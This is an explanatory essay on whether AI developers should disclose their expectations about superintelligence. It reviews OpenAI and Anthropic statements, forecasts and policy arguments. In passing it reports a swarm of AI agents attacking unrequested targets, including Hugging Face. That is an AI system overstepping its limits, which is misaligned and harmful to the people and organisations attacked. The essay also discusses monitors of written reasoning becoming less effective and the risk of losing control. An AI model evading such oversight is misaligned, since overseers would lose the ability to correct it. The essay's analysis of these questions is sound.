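# Whether AI developers should publicly disclose their expectations about transformative or superintelligent AI

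## What AI companies could disclose, and what they say now

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. These companies sell AI mainly as a tool for everyday work such as drafting text, answering questions and writing software. Some of their leaders also expect later systems to exceed human ability in nearly every field and remake the economy, and think humans may lose control of them. People disagree about whether developers should state such expectations openly. Advocates of candour want a developer to state them fully, and in the same terms, to every audience. Advocates of restraint think a developer may state only part of them, or tell only some audiences, provided it says nothing false. Sceptics regard talk of superhuman AI as marketing or as simply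 wrong.

A company's warnings about AI sometimes appear on the same web page as its advertising. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that rival developers urgently need shared safety standards. It appears below a menu with links for businesses and developers and a "Try ChatGPT" button. Eight days later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders wrote that they would sooner give up on superintelligence than surrender human control. Someone who visits the site only to use ChatGPT could easily miss both. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that most of the world thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, even though the company's systems can already beat the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions.

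### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Companies define AGI differently, so two forecasts of it may concern different events. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A system that automated only software and drug research might transform the economy yet fall well short of AGI.

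Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI now distinguishes this from control. Its leaders think that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Writers use the phrase for both partial and fully autonomous versions of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and said that Anthropic was not there yet. Three months later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Both statements can be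 true only if Amodei meant a partial version, in which AI speeds up research that people still direct. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's Spanish-language summary of his proposals, he explicitly distinguished in November between AI that assists development and "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without any human involvement. When a company uses the phrase without qualification, readers should check which version it means.

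### Five things a developer could disclose

In this debate, an expectation is a developer's belief about when very powerful AI will arrive, what it will do and how likely a catastrophe is. A developer could publish its expected dates. A date is useful to outsiders only if the developer also defines the event and says how confident it is, which a vague forecast like "powerful AI soon" doesn't do.

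It could publish its probability of catastrophe. This takes even more specification: which harm, over what period, and on what assumption about how developers and governments behave. If $a$ stands for a way in which the industry might behave, then the overall probability of a catastrophe $C$ is

$$P(C)=\sum_a P(C\mid a)\,P(a).$$

A company can truthfully say that the probability of catastrophe, $P(C\mid a)$, is tiny if everyone is careful, without saying how likely it thinks that is. Its overall probability of catastrophe is the sum of $P(C\mid a)P(a)$ over every case $a$, including those where some people are careless.

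A company could also explain why it builds the technology despite the danger, and publish its plan for making the technology safe or admit that it has no complete plan. Finally, it could disclose the unreleased capabilities that its beliefs are based on. Companies often use a model in their own work before the public knows it exists, a practice known as internal deployment, so their staff may have evidence that nobody outside has. For example, Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output shows when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

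A developer can be open about one of these without being open about the others. For example, it might give dates but withhold its internal evidence, or publish a long safety plan without estimating how likely the plan is to fail.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

Statements that outsiders attribute to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" may come from the company, an executive or an employee, and these are not always easy to tell apart. Amodei publishes essays on his own website and writes in the first person, yet he used the September essay to commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman's post about limits on superintelligence, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced, accompanied the company statement that he wrote with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the post, he added a personal remark that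 this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

Employees' published views usually come with a disclaimer. Favaro and Clark quoted colleagues on how AI had changed their work (one had not written any code for about five months) and noted that these were individual views, not company positions. *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture and published on OpenAI's website, describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation that market competition will push people to hand over the running of the economy to machines. Its author disclaims any authority to speak for OpenAI or its other employees, so publication on the site does not make this the company's forecast.

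Statements from the same company can differ even on factual matters. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while the June document gives the figure as "more than 80%". A footnote explains that the lower figure counts only lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, while the executives' figure includes scripts and experimental code. Companies usually don't explain such differences when they concern beliefs about the future.

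AI companies also write for different audiences. They publish essays for the public, product pages for customers, and essays such as Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* for legislators. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement directly with lawmakers. For investors, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the disclosure that US law requires before a first public sale of shares, in late October, as Michael Parekh (2026) noted in his newsletter. One executive may address several of these audiences within days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* pictured Amodei speaking at the Nasdaq exchange's studio on 19 November, ahead of the share sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked Congress on 30 November for a speed limit on AI development.

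### What the companies say

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic through November 2026. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but this does not mean that they say nothing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dates | OpenAI, November 2025: "more significant discoveries" by AI in 2028 and beyond; no date for superintelligence. OpenAI, November 2026: no date. | Anthropic, June 2026: tasks that take a person weeks, in 2027, if the trend holds; no date for full recursive self-improvement. |
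| Probability of catastrophe | OpenAI, November 2025: risks "potentially catastrophic"; no number. OpenAI, November 2026: no number. | Anthropic, June 2026: no number. Amodei, November 2026: no fixed probability exists; good choices can make the risks "very small". |
| Reasons for building anyway | OpenAI, November 2026: science, medicine, new businesses, national security. | Amodei, November 2026: large benefits; authoritarian states must not build it first; safe AI is possible. |
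| Plan for safety | OpenAI, November 2026: shared capability thresholds, with safeguards as the condition for passing each. | Anthropic, June 2026: alignment under full self-improvement is what it is "least certain about". Amodei, November 2026: five principles for legislation. |
| Unreleased capabilities | Pachocki, November 2026: internal measurements of training progress. | Anthropic, June 2026: internal data on coding, experiments and research judgement. |

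Anthropic's 2027 date is a piece of arithmetic that anyone can redo. It rests on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours two years later. Favaro and Clark put the current doubling time at roughly four months. After $m$ further months the horizon would be

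$$H(m)=12\times 2^{m/4}\ \text{hours},$$

which gives 96 hours after a year, or a little over two working weeks. So the forecast concerns even odds of success on long tasks of the kind that METR tests, mostly software. It is no forecast of superintelligence. On the document's own timeline, the stage at which AI systems train their successors has the label "20XX?".

OpenAI's dates are less definite. In November 2025, the company said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" about larger ones from 2028, though it could be wrong. Pachocki now thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) could come as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

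Both companies describe the odds of disaster in words rather than numbers. In 2025, OpenAI described two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society has time to adapt and conventional policy works. The other holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen, and that ordinary regulation probably cannot do much about it. OpenAI placed AI of roughly 2025 capability in the normal category and concluded that almost all uses of it should face minimal new regulation. For superintelligence, it wanted close cooperation with national governments and their safety institutes. It never said how likely it thought the second scenario was, which is the figure a legislator choosing between the two policies would most want.

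Favaro and Clark ranked three scenarios by likelihood. AI progress could stall, AI development could become largely automated while people still set the direction, or AI systems could build their successors unaided. They did not think a stall was likely, thought the world was probably heading for the second scenario, and called the third plausible. In the third, they wrote, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control, or the models might turn out sound enough to solve the problem themselves. They gave no probability for either outcome.

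Amodei goes further and says building AI shouldn't be thought of as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He has a point, but anyone with a view about what they will do can still estimate the risk, and Amodei himself calls it "very small" if they make the right choices. He is much more specific about the near term, where he gives a timeframe and a defined harm, though still no probability. His September essay cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

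Anthropic and OpenAI say more about their reasons for building advanced AI. Amodei acknowledges that his case depends on the belief that safe AI is possible, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Favaro and Clark add that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI's leaders cite competition as a guard against concentrated power. They also say that superintelligence should not be built if humans would lose control of it, but they do not say what finding would convince them that this would happen.

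The safety plans are partly proposals for others to adopt. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. According to Diario TI's summary, he gave no values for the capability thresholds. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

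OpenAI wants its first threshold to be based on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. According to Free Press Journal's summary, Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep up with the possible acceleration in training. He wants developers to hold at a common limit until they have something better, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. His remarks are the closest that either company has come, in what it has published on this subject, to saying that it lacks a tool it will need.

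Pachocki's essay also contains the most unusual disclosure about unreleased systems. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Over $N$ tokens of text kept out of its training, its average loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and its perplexity, with natural logarithms, is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, it said, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He also admits that OpenAI does not know what they will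 be and may not be testing for them.

It is debatable how much outsiders can learn from these figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for a disclosure that put it at a real disadvantage, and pointed out that the chart includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. But the measure covers only pretraining, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different data and split text into tokens differently. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same, so anyone who followed only this number would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

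Anthropic has published internal evidence about how its models perform at work. In one test, its researchers showed various Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments in real sessions when a staff member had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The sample favors the models, since Anthropic picked moments when the human had room to improve. On 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. This second result, which Anthropic published in a footnote, is important because the company thinks judgement about what to try next is the main thing that still separates today's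 AI from a system that could design its successor.

For Google and xAI, the evidence is remarks by individuals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The quote is second-hand, and an employee's comment is weak evidence of what Google DeepMind officially expects. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's September essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. If they did, the public would see less of what the companies' staff see and would depend more on what the companies chose to tell them.

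## The case for stating expectations openly

Most AI governance experts surveyed in spring 2023 agreed that companies trying to build AGI should publish their views on its risks and benefits, including how much risk they are willing to take in developing it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports the survey, in which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what these companies should do. Of the 51 who responded, 44 (86.3%) agreed with the statement about publishing views, 25 strongly and 19 somewhat. Four were neutral, two didn't know and one strongly disagreed.

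That figure is high, but almost every statement on the list did well. Average agreement across the statements was 85.2%, and this one ranked 29th by mean score. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, since respondents didn't have to say exactly what a company would publish. They also chose people who had worked on AGI safety and governance, so the sample probably included few who regard the subject as hype. About half of the respondents worked at the companies in question, and they supported publication as much as the others did.

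The survey is now mostly of historical interest. It did not cover expected dates, unreleased capabilities or respondents' reasons. Elsewhere, advocates of candour base their case on consent, coordination, honesty and preparation.

### Consent

The argument from consent starts with the people who bear the risk:

1. Anyone who exposes others to a grave risk needs their consent, or that of a government that represents them.
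2. Consent counts only if the people giving it know the important facts that those imposing the risk know.
3. Developers of very powerful AI may be exposing everyone to a grave risk, and some of their leaders think so.
4. What developers expect to happen is one of the important facts.

Therefore developers owe the public their expectations.

Some opponents of superintelligence already treat public agreement as a condition for building it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that called for a ban until there is a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It is hard to see how the public could buy in while developers keep their view of the danger to themselves. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people who want to build AGI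 should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than leaving opponents to show that they aren't.

Someone who reads that a company puts the chance of disaster at 10% hasn't consented to that risk, and no company could ask eight billion people one by one. In practice, legislatures would have to decide. The argument supports disclosure because legislatures need it before they can decide, but it doesn't show that disclosure would make the risk acceptable.

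A developer could accept all of this and still say that it owes people evidence, not opinions, just as a drug company gives regulators its trial results rather than its chief executive's private view of the drug. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, shows why opinions can matter too. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. An astronaut who knew only the managers' figure would not have known that people who worked on the shuttle thought the danger was about a thousand times greater. The managers' figure was also a target, not an estimate. A company's safety plan can mislead in the same way if readers assume that the company expects to achieve what it is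 aiming for.

The question of belief or evidence can be made more precise. Let $E$ be the evidence that a developer has published, $B$ its stated belief and $C$ a catastrophe. The belief tells outsiders something new only if

$$P(C\mid E,B)\neq P(C\mid E).$$

Outsiders can't currently judge the prospects of advanced AI as well as developers can. Developers use models internally that the public hasn't seen, and most legislators couldn't interpret the raw results even if they were published. If a developer had published all the evidence behind its expectations, and outsiders could assess it equally well, the developer could keep its opinion to itself. The more evidence a company withholds, the stronger its obligation to state what it expects and explain why, so that others can check whether its beliefs are self-serving or wrong.

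People need to know what an AI company is trying to build and how much risk it has decided to accept. Only the company can tell them, since no set of test results would reveal either.

### Coordination

Advocates of candour also think that it could help developers slow down together:

1. Several developers would rather that everyone slowed down than that everyone raced.
2. None of them will slow down alone, because a rival would take the lead.
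3. So each will slow down only if it expects the others to, and for that it has to know that they are worried, and that they know it is worried too.
4. Private worry gives nobody this knowledge.

Therefore developers who are worried should say so in public.

Everyone who hears a public statement knows that the others have heard it too, which separate private conversations can't achieve. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its preamble lists creating common knowledge as one of its purposes.

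Whether this is enough depends on what the developers want. Take two of them, and count the outcome in which both race as zero for each. A developer gains $s$ if both slow down, loses $l$ if it slows down alone, and gains $t$ if it races while its rival slows down. If it thinks that the rival will slow down with probability $p$, then it does better by slowing down when $ps-(1-p)l>pt$. For $s+l>t$, this means

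$$p>\frac{l}{s+l-t}.$$

If $s=1$, $l=4$ and $t=0$, the developer needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival will also slow down. A public statement by the rival that raises its confidence from 50% to 90% would change its decision. But if $t$ is also 1, so that winning the race is worth as much as a joint slowdown, the threshold is 100% and no statement by the rival can help. A developer that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, itself included, has no reason to want to win, but one that expects it to be safe and enormously profitable may well want to. Developers therefore need to learn that their rivals are worried enough to prefer a joint slowdown to winning, not just that they are worried.

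*Statement on AI extinction*, a forum post announcing the 2023 statement, lists Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the signatories and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The heads of three leading developers have therefore known since 2023 that the others take extinction seriously, and they kept racing. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that developers would slow down if they knew their rivals shared their concern. Its defenders can fairly reply that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down, so signing it showed concern but not what the signatory would do about it.

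*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a 2026 post, points out that Elon Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time. It argues that if they meant it, they should sign the statement, a 2025 call for a ban, which would make it harder for anyone to claim that coordination could never happen. Replies to the post suggest that they might not sign because people dislike endorsing things they think are unlikely, and because a chief executive who calls for a ban while building the technology looks like a hypocrite. One reply suggests making the condition explicit in the text, so that signatories would commit to stopping only if the world managed to coordinate. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it would expect to join a verified pause comes close to such a commitment.

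By September 2026, the companies were much more open about wanting to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as replying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is about what China would do, so American companies can't change his expectation by describing their own fears.

China could make a public statement too, but the United States would have to believe it. The Institute for Law & AI describes this difficulty in a commentary on the idea that the two countries could share their best models. Either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. The institute proposes a joint laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that neither side has to take the other's word. Public statements may help start negotiations, but developers would also need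 a way to check on each other before those statements could support a slowdown.

### Reasons for building, and for stopping

If a company says that it builds AGI only because of its circumstances, people can ask what would happen if the circumstances changed. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, asks companies to answer this in advance. It accepts that there are reasons that could make it more sensible to build AGI despite not knowing how to control it, and lists four examples:

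- A less careful company might otherwise get there first.
- A world with several competing AGI projects might be more dangerous.
- Another country, specifically China, might win.
- Researchers may need to work with today's large models in order to align the larger ones that are coming anyway.

The post then offers a model statement in which a company says that AGI is very dangerous and could cause extinction. The company says it wishes it did not have to build AGI, but is doing so because building it lowers the risk in the present situation. It also names "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping.

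This last part is the most useful because it turns an excuse into something outsiders can check. A company that cites careless rivals as its reason for building should be willing to stop if those rivals verifiably stop. One that says it needs large models for alignment research should explain which experiments it can't do with the models it already has. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plenty of reasons for building but only part of the rest. Amodei's condition for stopping, a belief that safe AI is impossible, depends on a change of opinion inside the company that outsiders couldn't observe.

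The model statement wouldn't suit every company. A commenter on the post doubts that companies wish they didn't have to build AGI, and quotes OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which presents AGI as a way to increase abundance and speed up science. A company that is glad to be building AGI would be lying if it signed the statement, and should say it is glad instead.

Another commenter suggests a smaller step. Each company would keep a web page with its views on the risk and link to it whenever it used a vague word like "catastrophe". The commenter's example, with invented numbers, gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than a billion people and a 3% chance that the company's own AI does so within five years. Even a quite optimistic page would satisfy the commenter, because it would give people a clear disagreement to discuss. The commenter suggests that all the companies publish at once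 so that none suffers for going first, though this might raise antitrust problems.

### Honesty

The argument from honesty doesn't depend on whether openness does any good. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, direct it mainly at AI safety researchers and campaigners, but they accuse company leaders too. Leahy was running the AI start-up Conjecture at the time. They describe people who would like AGI progress to stop, decide that this is infeasible, and so argue for something milder while taking care never to say anything false. Put as premises, their case is:

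1. It is lying to hide your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe something false.
2. Many safety researchers and company leaders privately think that AGI progress would already have stopped in a saner world. Many of the researchers also see more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if it doesn't stop.
3. In public they support milder measures, so their listeners predictably conclude that they think it is acceptable to continue.
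4. Lying in public about grave matters is wrong, even for people who plan to do good with the influence it brings them.

Therefore they should state their real beliefs in public.

Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or to pause, when its models reach certain capability levels. They say the safety community's support for these policies made their own call for a halt look like a fringe view. Companies could point to respected researchers who seemed to think there was an acceptable way to continue.

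But someone who supports a scaling policy may think that it works. One commenter on the post, who put the chance of doom at roughly 35%, thought that good scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%. That commenter disagreed with Leahy and Alfour rather than secretly agreeing with them. Leahy and Alfour also rely on private conversations that nobody else can check. Departures such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026 give outsiders other evidence of what staff believe, though only about the people who speak up.

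Their definition of lying is also too broad. One commenter takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't usually mention it, so most acquaintances presumably believe, falsely, that the commenter takes none. Nobody would call that a lie. The commenter cites the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is giving them as much information as the conversation calls for. Listeners therefore take silence to mean there is nothing to report only when the subject is relevant to the conversation, and an iron supplement usually isn't.

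The commenters also disagreed about whether Jason Matheny had been honest at a Senate committee hearing. Senator Peters asked three witnesses whether AI posed apocalyptic risks and how soon people should worry about them. The first two played the possibility down. Matheny, the third, who some commenters assumed was privately worried, said it was a very difficult question and talked about whether AGI was nearer or further away than people thought. One commenter thought this would count as a lie on a strict standard. Another thought Matheny had understood the question to be about timing and answered it honestly. A third thought he had avoided the question, and so had hidden his view but not lied.

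The third reading seems the most accurate, but the choice of word matters less than what the senator could reasonably infer. Because he had raised the subject himself, he could expect a witness with a strong view to state it, so an evasive answer would tend to make him think the witness had none. This suggests a narrower rule than Leahy and Alfour's: leaving out a belief is deceptive when the listener has good reason to expect that a speaker who held it would mention it.

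What the rule requires of AI companies depends on the context. A page advertising a writing assistant can leave out superintelligence without deceiving anybody. But testimony about the future of employment is deceptive if the witness expects AI to do most jobs within a few years and doesn't say so, and so is a safety plan that omits its authors' doubts that it will work. These omissions are about as bad as lying, even if every sentence is true.

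The rule of stating expectations openly applies more clearly to beliefs about danger than to opinions about policy. One commenter pointed to climate scientists, arguing that they helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was real, but harmed it when activists pushed them to endorse shrinking the economy. A company can be completely candid about the odds of catastrophe and still think a pause is a bad idea, in which case it should say that too.

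### Does blunt speech persuade?

Leahy and Alfour concede that honest people will lose influence in the short term, but Nate Soares doubts that they have to. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2025, before the book came out, that people who worry about extinction are too timid when they talk to politicians. He thinks listeners will treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to treat it as an obvious and serious problem if the speaker does. He also thinks diluted arguments make people suspicious, because the proposal seems too small for the concern behind it.

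He describes a dinner where the boldest thing his companions would say to an elected official was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. In reply, the official described much bigger worries, including recursive self-improvement and extinction, possibly starting within three years.

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had complained that regulation would put the United States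 behind China, and J.D. Vance had complained that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares concluded that politicians saw an ordinary fight over regulating a new industry, and he thought that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

Soares admits that he and his friend each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed, so it doesn't show which of them is right. There is also some evidence against his view. A critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that it was unclear whose vote it would have won. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. If so, bluntness would have lost votes in this case, and its benefits would have had to come later.

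His better evidence is the response to the book, which doesn't soften its message. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time to read it. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, including some officials who praised the book in private. Endorsing a book also carries much less risk than voting for a law.

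Timing may explain part of the disagreement. One participant, whose policy report was written mostly in 2023, recalled strong resistance then to words like "extinction" and even "AGI", and thought it had gone by 2025. Another thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, blunt speakers would have benefited from the change more than they caused it. Soares's friend similarly said that courage might not have worked in 2023, even if it works in 2025.

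It is also unclear how far Soares's advice applies to companies. Politicians have no reason to think he is trying to sell them AI, and they may interpret the same words differently when they come from someone who is.

### Preparation

The argument from preparation requires only that people use what they hear:

1. Governments, employers and workers can reduce the harm from a large change if they start early, and some preparations take years.
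2. Developers can see parts of the change coming before other people can.
3. Nobody can plan for something that they know nothing about.

Therefore developers should say what they expect while there is still time to act on it.

A student choosing a degree has to guess what work will be available several years later, and a government that wants to redesign unemployment insurance needs time to pass a law and set up the system. A developer's forecast can help both even if it is uncertain. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 10%. A developer that keeps quiet until it is confident leaves people no time for precautions that would have been worthwhile much earlier. Exaggeration is also harmful, because people who act on an inflated forecast take precautions they didn't need, and the student might give up on a good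 career.

Developers' head start over outsiders depends on the subject. Outsiders could have worked out Anthropic's 2027 forecast from METR's public measurements, but they depend on developers for information about unreleased models. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof came from an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest product at the time, and outsiders learned what the model could do only when OpenAI chose to tell them.

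Governments have received general warnings about AI, such as the 2023 statement, but they usually lack specific forecasts. A finance ministry can't do much with a warning that AI may be transformative. When Schuett and colleagues asked respondents to their 2023 survey what was missing from their list of practices, some had more practical ideas. One suggestion was that companies should publicly predict how often AI will cause harmful incidents. Another was that they should track and report how well their models can automate AI research. A third was an annual report comparing the effects a company predicted with those that occurred, including its evidence and assumptions. Few suggestions came from more than one respondent, so these ideas don't have the broad support that the listed practices had. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball have since proposed legally requiring companies to disclose more.

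The annual report would be especially useful to planners, because past errors would show them how much weight to put on the next forecast. It would also help companies answer officials who later ask why nobody warned them. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post imagined a government asking this after an AI disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, when experts admit that they had seen it coming. A company that had published only general warnings could say that it did warn them, but officials could reasonably reply that it gave them nothing they could plan around.

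## The case for saying less

Some people who expect superintelligence, and fear it, still think that developers should be careful about how much they say. The most prominent reasons come from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. In it he explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of powerful AI:

- Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks, so it is more useful to talk about risks.
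- A company that dwells on AI's benefits sounds like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the dangers.
- Many AI leaders talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and it is dangerous to think of companies as shaping the world on their own.
- People who discuss radical futures often do so in a science-fiction tone, which makes others take them less seriously.

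All four are reasons for saying little about benefits. In the same passage, Amodei said that Anthropic would probably keep talking a lot about risks. He then described the benefits at length because he thought fear alone was not enough to motivate people. Citing the essay to defend silence about risks is therefore a misreading.

Warnings can sound like science fiction too. Amodei's complaint was about tone and cultural baggage, not whether the predicted technologies were possible. But if a company leaves out a prediction because it sounds silly, readers can't tell whether the company also thinks it is false.

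He avoids the term AGI for a similar reason, calling it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", which he defined as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He said it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. That definition and timeline told readers more than "AGI soon" would have, so avoiding the term didn't hide what he expected.

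Schacht's *Dario on AGI* quotes another reason from an interview with Amodei. Someone in 1995 might have looked forward to the day supercomputers arrived, but computers just kept getting faster and never crossed a threshold. Amodei thinks AI is improving in the same way. If he is right, any single date for AGI is somewhat arbitrary, though a developer could still say when it expects AI to handle a month-long research project.

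Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on an advance copy, reported his worry that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. In the essay, he asked people to discuss risks without quasi-religious talk of doom, to admit uncertainty and to keep government intervention narrow. He also wrote that the first step was for those closest to the technology to "simply tell the truth". So his restraint is mostly about tone and policy. The arguments for withholding expectations go further than his position, and some are much better than others.

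### Racing

After a confident prediction of superintelligence, investors may spend more because they expect to make a fortune, and rival governments may spend more because they fear losing a decisive advantage. That spending brings the technology closer and makes the prediction look more credible. According to a passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, if Beijing thinks it is behind the United States, its attempts to catch up could raise the overall risk of an AI catastrophe. An American company's forecast could strengthen Beijing's belief that it is behind.

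But the effect depends on what the company forecasts. Suppose that a rival will start a crash programme if the expected gain exceeds the cost $c$. Let $q$ be the chance that the technology is achievable soon, $d$ the chance that the winner loses control of it, $W$ the value of winning and $L$ the loss from a disaster. The rival starts the programme when

$$q\,[(1-d)W-dL]>c.$$

Suppose $W=L=100$ and $c=5$. A rival that sees no danger and puts $q$ at 4% expects to gain 4, which is less than $c$, so it stays out. If a forecast raises its $q$ to 10%, the expected gain rises to 10 and the rival enters. If the same forecast also convinces it that $d$ is 30%, the expected gain falls back to 4 and it stays out. The most dangerous thing to publish would therefore be an early date with no mention of risk. However, a rival might not believe the warning, particularly if it suspects the company of trying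 to scare off competitors.

There is good evidence that expectations attract money. Amodei attributes recent spending on data centres to investors who anticipate growth from AI, since he doesn't think productivity gains from AI have contributed much to American growth yet. This doesn't show that developers' published forecasts created those expectations, because investors can also try the products and look at sales.

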